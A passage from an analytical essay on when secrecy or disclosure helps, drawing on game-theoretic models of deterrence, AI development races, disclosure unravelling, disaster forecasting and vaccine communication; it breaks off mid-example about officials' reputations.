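Defenders of secrecy can reply that the law already tolerates much uncertainty. Courts often prefer broad standards to precise rules, and Ederer and colleagues cite two arguments for this. Weisbach argued in 2000 that vagueness can reduce the gaming of tax rules, and Scott and Triantis in 2006 that vague terms in a contract can encourage people to honour its spirit instead of its narrowest reading. A precise public limit of 50 likewise gives a developer no reason to go lower, and may give it a reason to tune its model to whatever the score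 measures.

This reply justifies vagueness better than it justifies secrecy. A duty to take "reasonable care" is vague, but everyone can read it, and courts that apply it usually give reasons that others can learn from and challenge. A developer that fails a secret standard may not learn, even afterwards, what it should have done. Private test questions can avoid this objection if the authority publishes the subject and the pass mark, and draws questions for every developer in the same way.

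## Hidden strength: deterrence and technology races

A state can deter an attack with weapons it has or with weapons its enemies only suspect it has. In the late 1990s Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle this but rejected a suggestion that he remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use this example and ask whether the world would be safer if such states had to accept inspections.

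### Doubt in place of weapons

In their model, a small state decides whether to start a weapons programme, which may fail, and whether to admit inspectors. A strong state then decides whether to attack. The strong state may be a dove, which would rather not attack; a hawk, which attacks whether or not the small state has weapons; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small state is probably unarmed. The small state doesn't know which type it faces.

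Suppose 30 per cent of strong states are doves, 10 per cent are hawks and 60 per cent are opportunists. The small state loses 10 if it is attacked, or 6 if it has weapons to fight back with. A weapons programme lowers its payoff by 0.75 and succeeds three times in four. An opportunist gains 2 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 8 by attacking an armed one. The strong state loses 2 if it leaves an armed state alone, because the weapons may spread.

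If inspections are compulsory, hawks and opportunists attack an unarmed state, but only hawks attack an armed one. The small state therefore always starts a programme, which cuts its expected loss from 7 to 2.95, including the cost of the programme.

Without inspections, the small state starts a programme only one time in three, so it has weapons a quarter of the time. An opportunist then loses 0.5 on average whether it attacks or holds back, so it is indifferent between the two. A quarter of opportunists attack, which brings the total chance of an attack to 25 per cent. With that chance of an attack, a secret programme is worth exactly what it costs, so the small state has no reason to start one more often.

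| | Compulsory inspections | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small state has weapons | 75% | 25% |
| Small state's average payoff | −2.95 | −2.50 |
| Dove's average payoff | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Opportunist's average payoff | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Average payoff of a hawk that gains 12 from attacking an unarmed state and 2 from attacking an armed one | 4.5 | 9.5 |

Everyone gains from doubt here because it replaces weapons, but with other numbers, some parties lose. If the programme costs 0.5 but works only half the time, an opportunist averages 0 with inspections and −0.5 without them, because inspectors would show it which programmes had failed. If the programme works three times in four but costs 1.2, half the opportunists attack, and the small state loses 4.0 under doubt but only 3.4 under inspection. If weapons are so expensive that an inspected state wouldn't try to build them,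 the strong state gains nothing by allowing doubt.

Doubt does harm by causing mistaken attacks. In the example, one in four attacks by opportunists hits an armed state that the attacker would have left alone had it known the state was armed. Iraq suffered a different kind of mistake when the United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons. If the main aim of the invasion was to remove them, doubt about whether Iraq had them provoked the attack that Saddam Hussein had hoped it would prevent.

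Baliga and Sjöström assume that a few small states have "crazy" leaders who might share weapons with terrorists. An armed state could otherwise deter an opportunistic strong state by showing its weapons, but if the strong state takes the display as a sign of a crazy leader, it will attack. Armed states therefore keep quiet, which also protects unarmed states that keep quiet, because the strong state can't tell them apart. If the strong state had no such fear, armed states would reveal their weapons and it would know which states were unarmed.

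Talking beforehand can help the strong state. In one equilibrium, opportunists demand inspections, while hawks, the type most determined to attack, send the same conciliatory message as doves. They do so because neither type needs to know whether the small state has weapons, and both prefer that it has none.

Israel's nuclear policy fits only part of this theory. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and Baliga and Sjöström quote a newspaper's explanation that an explicit position could invite sanctions or encourage an arms race in the Middle East. In the model, too, an armed state has a reason to keep quiet. But other governments widely assume that Israel has the weapons, so doubt about whether it does can't add much deterrence. Israel's silence mainly avoids an official admission that other governments might have to respond to.

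Doubt matters more for states that have a nuclear programme but no assembled weapon. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists doubt as one of three ways such a programme can bring political benefits, but notes that many scholars are sceptical.

In its policy on Taiwan, the United States conceals an intention rather than a weapon. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models a great power that wants to deter an attack on a partner without encouraging the partner to neglect its own defence. Suppose China will attack if it thinks the chance of American intervention is below 60 per cent, and Taiwan will pay for strong defences only if it thinks the chance is below 40 per cent. If both know that the chance is 50 per cent, Taiwan does not build strong defences and China attacks. If they know only that the chance is between 20 and 80 per cent, and each plans for the worst, China assumes it is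 80 per cent and does not attack, while Taiwan assumes it is 20 per cent and builds strong defences.

The policy depends on ambiguity in the decision theorist's sense, which means that the probabilities are unknown. An announced lottery could not replace it, because if both sides knew that the chance of US intervention was 50 per cent, China would attack a poorly defended Taiwan. The policy also depends on both sides being cautious. If each hoped for the best instead, China would plan for a 20 per cent chance of intervention and Taiwan for 80 per cent, and the result would be the same.

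### When speed costs safety

Some technologies are dangerous to develop, not just to use, because a competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams building a powerful AI system.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

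Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It gives up if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses safety Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with one just under 0.4. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to 80 per cent, and a lead of 1 reduces it to zero.

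If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose higher safety levels. When there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, each sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8 and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The winner is reckless only if both teams are weak.

In this example, teams that don't even know their own capabilities choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 from that level would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add one percentage point to the chance of disaster in the half of races the team would win anyway. These effects cancel out, so the team gains nothing by cutting corners.

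The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, publishing capabilities raises the risk. Doubling μ makes differences in capability matter more than cutting corners, and it cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are private but only to about half when they are public. Private capabilities are dangerous when both teams are weak, and public capabilities are dangerous when the teams are close in capability. As μ rises, two weak teams become rare faster than two closely matched ones. The third row shows that even in this model, openness can help when enmity is low and capability matters less. Armstrong and colleagues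 found both patterns, though they are better known for warning that information is dangerous.

Not knowing one's own capability is always the safest condition in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but an authority can't easily choose it, because a developer that has tested its AI knows something about its capability. Armstrong and colleagues replied that developers may know their resources well and still not know how hard AI is to build. Their model also leaves out the main benefit of testing, that a developer may discover a danger and correct it.

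### How much luck decides the race

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, so when two teams are nearly level, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept its payoffs and its trade-off between speed and safety, but added luck. In their model, the chance that state 1 wins is

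exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and m is how decisive the race is. A state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 per cent of the time if m = 1, 73 per cent if m = 10 and 99 per cent if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result becomes the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Luck has a large effect on safety when rivals know that they are evenly matched. The payoffs imply that each rival then chooses a safety level of 2/(m·e), capped at 1. With e = 1, safety is 1 at m = 2, 0.5 at m = 4 and 0.1 at m = 20. As m grows, safety approaches zero, which matches Armstrong and colleagues' result for a tie.

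Disclosure leads rivals to cut corners if they discover they are close together, and to compete less if they discover they are far apart. Under secrecy, a weak state takes risks because it fears being behind. As the race becomes less decisive, the corner-cutting caused by disclosure fades quickly. The risk-taking caused by secrecy fades more slowly, because a state that doesn't know its rival's position changes its behaviour less. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public capabilities are safer than private ones unless the race is highly decisive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises the exception as a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

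In one calculation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a highest capability of 1.44, making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private once m exceeds 6. But the added risk can be small. With the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk that approaches about 49 per cent under either policy as m grows without limit.

The two papers therefore disagree less than they appear to. Whether a government or an AI developer should reveal its capability depends on how reliably a small cut in safety would win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter more early in a technology's development. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take,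 and its spending on the project rose sharply.

They also compare four historical cases:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Soviet and American long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

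Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American arsenal had grown to more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

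These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force rather than just keeping quiet about it. Most members of the treaty had never been racing to build a bomb. And a disaster for both sides caused by an engineer's shortcut was not the main danger in the missile and satellite races. But the missile case does qualify Baliga and Sjöström's argument. Doubt about a state's weapons may reduce its need to build them, but it may also lead its rival to build more. Their model excludes this response because the strong state is already armed and chooses only whether to attack.

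Emery-Xu and colleagues first assume that only the winner of a race can cause a disaster, but in an AI race several competitors may run dangerous tests before anyone wins. If the loser's tests add to the danger, each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and so takes less care. With full enmity, no information about capabilities, and the winner and loser contributing equally to the danger, a state that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 under the original assumption chooses 0.4.

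Knowing who is behind can also make a bargain possible. In *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency), the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact requires some knowledge of the gap between the two, and Jensen and colleagues report that it can work only if they are not too close in the race. Armstrong and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it hard to build the trust an agreement needs.

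### Restraint between rivals that can watch each other

In these models of racing, each competitor chooses its safety level once, but real AI developers can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can *race*, developing as fast as possible, or *pace*, advancing together no faster than safety research does.

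In this numerical example, a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year, while safety advances by half a unit. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent. Firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. The yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Both firms start with the same capability, and safety starts at that level too. The table gives the value of each path as a multiple of current yearly profit.

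| Yearly rate of disaster | Value if both race forever | Value if both pace forever | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 7.5% | 8 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing, but not racing regardless of what the rival does |

At 3 per cent, the risk is too low to make the firms hold back. Either firm could guarantee itself a payoff of at least 12.5 by racing, so permanent pacing would collapse. At 7.5 per cent, both firms prefer to pace, but racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down when its rival will race regardless gains safety only briefly, if at all, and loses ground. At 12 per cent, a leader gains more from even a brief period without risk than it loses by giving up part of its lead.

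The boundaries are 5 and 10 per cent in this example. In general they are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research, α is how much a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. If the risk grows with the distance from safety, the firms compare an average that reflects how they discount the future. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which favours pacing.

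These firms consider only their profits, so they may not pace themselves even when the risk is far too high for everyone else. A firm that also cared about harm to the public would be more willing to do so.

### What a hidden model changes

In the same paper, Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. Each firm promises to pace, and to race if it discovers that the other has broken its promise. A firm that cheats can race unobserved for the length of the lag. In the example, a two-year lag lets it build a lead of one unit. Its rival can then race too, but can't close the gap, so the cheat's profits stay about 10 per cent higher until disaster strikes.

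The longest lag that still allows pacing is about one year if the yearly disaster rate is 5.5 per cent, two years at 6 per cent and six years at 7.5 per cent. At 10 per cent or above, the firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because a firm wants to stay level with safety even if its rival cheats. Below 5 per cent, they cannot sustain pacing even with complete openness. Hidden models therefore matter most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long.

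This reason for disclosure differs from the one in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where information helps or harms by changing what rivals believe about their chances when they make a single decision. Here, information lets each firm hold back only if the other does. Openness endangers evenly matched firms in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but even they can both hold back if each would quickly see the other speed up.

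*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that decide when to stop racing permanently and discover a rival's stop only after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, no firm can expect its own stop to lead the other to stop soon enough, and both may race until disaster is certain. Openness doesn't guarantee that they will stop, because racing is an equilibrium whatever the delay. Firms that expect a race can get one however well they observe each other.

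Faster news can have the opposite effect if each firm also suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. Each firm then wants to see the other stop first. When confirmation arrives quickly, a firm loses little by waiting for it, so at intermediate levels of trust a modest improvement in observation can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once. A further improvement restores it, so a little transparency may be worse than either much less or much more.

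### Unreleased AI models in 2026

AI developers already have models that their rivals can't fully observe. Fudenberg and Koh based their lag on the gap between deployed and internal models, citing a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Because of this lag, companies and governments that judge a developer by what it sells have an incomplete picture of the race.

AI company leaders have described their problem in terms close to the theory's. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei publicly proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research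 and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

Their statements show that they recognise a common interest, but not that restraint is an equilibrium. Musk, Altman and Hassabis could all endorse pacing in September and still race in private, so their endorsements are no more binding than a central bank's promise of low inflation. A company's own figures for an unreleased model are also weak evidence unless someone independent can verify them. A company secretly breaking an agreement would want to understate its progress, while one hoping to scare off a competitor might exaggerate it, as Khrushchev did.

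Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that follows research inside the company. It could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment, without having to publish how the model works. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm needs to know only whether its rival has gone faster than agreed, so a verified "yes" or "no" could be enough. That answer would be a coarse report, like a bank grade, and would reveal less to competitors than a full set of scores.

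The evaluator would still have a hard task. The model treats capability and safety as single numbers on the same scale and assumes that everyone knows how fast safety is advancing. Companies may disagree about both, and each would benefit from a definition that favours its own models. The evaluator would also need to see all the important research, since a company could meet the agreed limit on one project and exceed it on another.

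The version with a lag leaves out part of the danger because it assumes that an AI model brings neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. In practice a company may use an unreleased model for its own research, and the METR report that Fudenberg and Koh cite concerned the risks of using AI agents internally. If the danger begins before the profit does, cheating becomes less attractive to the company. But outsiders bear a risk that they don't know about and so can't take precautions against.

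In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader argument against secret development. If a company trains a highly advanced system in secret, only a small group inside it can judge whether the system is safe, and that group gains power that nobody outside can check. This argument applies even to a company far ahead of its competitors. The racing models treat that case as fairly safe, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model such a leader can take full precautions without losing the race. But a leader can spend heavily on precautions and still choose the wrong ones, and outside researchers might notice the mistake.

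Defenders of secrecy can answer that an announcement may itself start a race, as Sputnik did. The launch led President Eisenhower to revive a delayed satellite project, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Detailed results might also help people misuse a model. Both objections are stronger against publishing proof of a breakthrough or the method behind it than against telling an evaluator or a regulator that the system exists, how capable it is and what precautions the company has taken.

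Even confidential disclosure is risky if the news leaks and rivals learn that they are close behind. The danger again depends on how decisive the race is. If developers believe that a few weeks' lead will settle everything, they may respond to the news by cutting corners, whether or not they are right. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn against exaggerated claims that progress is rapid and certain, which can make a race more dangerous than the technology alone would.

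## What people infer from silence, and what happens to trust

Rivals, depositors and taxpayers often know that an authority is keeping something from them, and they can draw conclusions from that alone. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out when such inferences lead to unravelling, in which nearly everyone discloses even though no law requires it.

### How silence unravels

Suppose many firms make water filters, and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own filter's quality and can prove it with a free laboratory certificate. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

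If no firm shows a certificate, buyers pay the average, 50. A firm whose filter is worth 80 can get 80 by showing its certificate, so it does, and so does every other firm above 50. The remaining filters average 25, so buyers pay only 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5, and so on. After six rounds, buyers pay less than 1 for a filter without a certificate. Buyers who can work this out will assume from the start that a silent firm has the worst filter, so every firm except the worst discloses at once.

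This requires that disclosure is free and that buyers can trust the certificates, know that every firm has tested its filter, and are sceptical of silence. The table relaxes one condition at a time.

| Change to the example | Firms that keep a result quiet | Average quality of all silent firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the worst | 0 |
| A certificate costs 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| One firm in ten has no test result | Those below 24 | 24 |
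| Half the firms have no test result | Those below 41 | 41 |
| Half the buyers assume that a silent firm is average | Those below 33 | 17 |
| Nobody can check a certificate | All, in effect | 50 |

When some firms have no test result, buyers can't tell them from firms hiding a bad one. A firm with a bad result therefore benefits if buyers doubt that it ran the test. When half the buyers are credulous and pay 50 for a silent firm's filter, and the other half are sceptical and pay 17, the average is 33, so a firm with a filter worth 30 earns more by saying nothing.

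All the firms in this example also want to look as good as possible. Unravelling never starts among the armed states in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because showing their weapons could provoke an attack.

Real markets unravel only partly. According to the research survey in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), food makers with good nutritional values tend to publish them voluntarily, while those with bad ones often don't. Mandatory labels then shift demand towards better products. Sellers can also delay bad news or bury it in complicated documents. Compulsory disclosure can have side effects. Public report cards on health care changed how providers behaved, but also gave them a reason to prefer patients who were likely to do well.

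### Whether people are sceptical enough

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, the receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted those reactions accurately. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

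Senders can gain by staying silent when receivers guess too high in response. Suppose, for example, that the secret is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the sender earns more the higher the receiver's guess. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, senders with a 1 or a 2 will withhold their number. The withheld numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess too high by 1 on average. If receivers kept seeing the true numbers afterwards, they would lower their guess to 1.5. Senders with a 2 would then disclose it, and silence would come to mean 1.

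Feedback helps people learn to be sceptical of silence, so we can expect less from scepticism outside the laboratory when feedback is slow or missing. Diners quickly learn whether a restaurant is bad, but people who hear nothing about a dam's safety may never find out what the silence meant, or may find out only when the dam fails.

Erlei and colleagues tested how people use disclosed information in a simulated market for AI systems. Participants completed three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of low quality. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score. The data quality score indicated how well the system would handle new cases. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and another group saw both in a market with many bad systems.

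Participants who saw no scores delegated too rarely when there were few bad systems and too often when there were many. They learned little over the rounds. Showing the accuracy score helped people choose better systems, though it did not make them delegate more. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

People who saw both scores avoided bad systems but still used AI too little. They delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and lost about 20 per cent compared with delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason. They conclude that simple disclosure rules may work better than full disclosure. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because they tried full disclosure in just one market,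 the one with the most bad systems. It also doesn't test unravelling, because the researchers, not the sellers, decided which scores to show.

### Why it is hard to stay quiet

A sceptical audience is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a secret on someone else's behalf. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, in which an attacker faces a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table shows what each side gets from each of the attacker's three options.

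| What the attacker does | Defender's payoff if strong | Defender's payoff if weak | Attacker's payoff if the defender is strong | Attacker's payoff if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Launches a minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Launches a major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |

An attacker who doesn't know how strong the defender is chooses a minor attack. This brings the attacker 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for staying away and 0.5 for a major attack. The defender gets 2.

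Now suppose the defender has a loyal adviser, in the paper an AI system, that knows how strong the defender is and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the adviser will announce it, because the attacker will then stay away and the defender will get a payoff of 3. The attacker therefore takes silence to mean that the defender is weak and responds with a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the adviser does the best it can for the defender in each case.

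The defender would be better off if the adviser promised never to say anything and people believed it. But nobody would believe a bare promise, because the adviser would want to break it whenever the defender was strong. If the adviser can bind itself in advance, the defender gets 2 again.

Private advice can cause the same kind of harm. In another of the paper's examples, an adviser privately tells the defender the state of the world. The attacker can't hear the message but knows the defender will get it, so it changes its plans. The defender ends up with a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

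An authority that wants "no comment" to mean nothing must refuse to comment on good news too. A supervisor that announces every year that it has found no problems will cause alarm the first time it says nothing. Governments that neither confirm nor deny certain facts have to give the same answer even when a denial would be true and convenient.

Doubt about what the adviser knows can take the place of commitment. Suppose the adviser in the example learns the defender's strength only 60 per cent of the time, and the attacker can't tell whether it has. Silence may now mean that the adviser doesn't know, so the attacker responds with a minor attack. The defender averages 2.3, more than it would with no adviser. If the adviser knows 90 per cent of the time, silence again leads to a major attack, and the defender averages −3.65. The attacker's response changes when the adviser's chance of knowing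 passes two thirds, so an authority with a reputation for knowing everything has the most difficulty staying silent safely.

### Warnings that shift the work

A government that warns of disasters can often prepare for them too, and people who expect it to act may leave the preparations to it. *Strategic Obscurity in the Forecasting of Disasters* (Aoyagi, 2012) shows that the government may then choose an inaccurate forecast even if a perfect one is free.

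Suppose a serious flood comes one year in ten. The government can put up barriers at a cost of 4, and households can lay sandbags at a cost of 1. If a flood comes and only one side has prepared, the government values the barriers at 6 and the sandbags at 10. Households gain 3.5 from barriers alone and 4 from sandbags alone. Sandbags are worth only 0.5 to them if the barriers are already up, so they won't lay any if they expect the government to put up barriers.

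With a perfect forecast, households know the government will put up barriers before a flood, so they do nothing. Suppose instead that the forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not a flood is coming. Because floods are rare, a warning means only a 50 per cent chance of a flood. At those odds, barriers are worth 3 on average, which is less than they cost, so the government does not put them up. Households know this and lay sandbags, which are worth 2 to them.

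| | No forecast | Perfect forecast | Forecast right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares after a warning | Nobody | Government | Households |
| Government's average gain | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Households' average gain | 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The poor forecast commits the government not to act. If it were right more than about 95 per cent of the time, the government would want to put up barriers whenever households failed to prepare, so households could again rely on the government instead of preparing. The government avoids learning too much rather than withholding what it learns, and the public can see this because satellites and supercomputers are hard to hide.

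The government can gain slightly more by blurring its advice as well. In this example, it could recommend sandbags after every warning and after 23 per cent of reassuring forecasts, which would raise its own gain from 0.90 to 0.92 but reduce the households' gain from 0.18 to zero. Aoyagi looks for the policy that is best for the government, which may count benefits that households ignore, such as less damage to roads and schools. But households would prefer the perfect forecast, and a government that spent less on forecasting for this reason would pass its costs on to them.

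Too many exaggerated warnings can lead people to ignore accurate ones. Suppose an epidemic is severe one winter in four. Staying at home does a household 2 units of harm but prevents 5 in a severe winter, so the household stays at home if it thinks the chance of a severe winter is above 40 per cent. The health authority also wants people to stay at home in some mild winters, to protect others. If it warns in every severe winter and a third of the mild ones, a warning means a 50 per cent chance of a severe winter, and people comply. If it instead warns in every severe winter and two thirds of the mild ones, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and people who know the authority's record will ignore every warning, even in severe winters.

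The harm from exaggeration depends on whether people keep track of how accurate an authority's past warnings were. An authority may exaggerate without consequence at first, then find that people ignore its warnings when the danger is greatest.

### Does the public panic?

Officials sometimes withhold bad news because they fear people will panic. Enrico Quarantelli and other sociologists who have studied disasters since the 1950s have found that mass panic is rare.

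Economic research that Aoyagi cites also gives little support to the fear of panic. Brookshire and colleagues found in 1985 that the standard theory of rational choice described reasonably well how people dealt with earthquake risk. In the 1970s, Howe and Cochrane found that the authorities responsible for clearing snow were reluctant to respond to any but the most severe snowstorm forecasts. Aoyagi notes that people overreact to some small risks and underreact to some fairly large ones. An authority that assumes the public will always overreact is therefore likely to make mistakes in both directions.

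An accurate warning can do harm by setting off a bank run, even if nobody panics. Someone who expects others to withdraw their savings may be sensible to withdraw hers too, since the bank may have nothing left by the time the last depositors arrive. Most warnings don't create this problem. One household's sandbags don't make its neighbour's useless, and one person's decision to stay at home during an epidemic makes others safer. To justify silence, an authority needs to show that one person's sensible reaction would harm others, not just that people will be frightened.

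### What candour does to trust

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested whether openness about a vaccine's drawbacks puts people off. Their experiments, with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, compared vague messages with open ones that disclosed either the vaccine's good features or its bad ones.

Openness about a vaccine's negative features could make people less willing to be vaccinated, but it increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* says that vague messages lowered acceptance, but the abstract of the study it describes claims only that they failed to raise it.

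Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argued that health authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth having to people who hesitate over a specific drawback, but that explanations are less likely to help if people feel the authorities misled them. This is a reasonable case for accepting a short-term loss. But the experiments measured what people said after reading a message, so they can't show whether the extra trust would last or lead more people to be vaccinated later.

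Candour doesn't always put people off. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* reports two British experiments. In the first, with 2,097 people, detailed information, including clinical trial results, had no significant effect on beliefs about the vaccines' effectiveness, worries about side effects or intentions to get vaccinated.

Admitting uncertainty doesn't always build trust either. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to emphasise that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, although the scientific consensus is that there is no link. Psychologists led by the University of Vienna tested the new message on 2,989 American adults. People who read it thought side effects more likely and were less inclined to be vaccinated, according to LISAvienna, a Viennese life-science organisation. The message also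 reduced trust in health authorities, the University of Erfurt reports. Even small changes in official wording can affect trust and behaviour, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026).

This result probably differs from Petersen's because of what people could do with the information. Readers can weigh a stated side effect against the protection a vaccine gives, but they can't weigh a statement that nobody has ruled out a link, which in this case also misrepresented the evidence. Robert Böhm, who led the Vienna study, recommended that authorities always explain how an uncertainty fits into the overall state of research and say clearly what people should do.

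Much less is known about what happens when people discover that an authority has hidden something. The experiments compared different messages and did not test how people react to such a discovery. The nearest evidence comes from *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Among those 265, about 91 per cent blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61 per cent felt key information was missing, such as the vaccine's harms or how uncertain its effects were.

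The respondents were already hesitant, and they were explaining their attitudes after the fact. Some may have distrusted the authorities first and found reasons later. The survey therefore can't show how much concealment reduced trust, though it suggests that publishing more information is of limited use if people can't understand it.

Whether concealing a risk raises uptake overall depends on how likely discovery is. Suppose hiding a rare side effect would raise uptake by 5 percentage points in this campaign, while discovery would lower it by 20 points in the next. If the two campaigns matter equally, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. The 20-point figure is a guess, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. But a side effect seen in thousands of patients by thousands of doctors will probably not stay secret for long.

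Concealment also gains nothing if people notice it immediately. In Petersen's experiments, vague messages reduced trust without increasing acceptance. An authority may do better in the short run if nobody suspects it has anything to disclose, but that is close to deception.

### Officials who protect themselves

Officials may also want secrecy to protect their own reputations, but making everything they do public can make their advice worse. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between information about what an expert did and information about the results. Revealing what the expert did can do harm because experts may ignore what they know and do what people expect a capable expert to do.

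Suppose an official must recommend policy A or policy B, and A is the right choice 70 per cent of the time. Half of all officials are able, meaning their private judgement is always correct. The others are right half the time, and officials don't know which kind they are. An official whose judgement favours B has a 56 per cent chance of being right, so she should recommend B. If all officials follow their judgement, they are right 75 per cent of the time.

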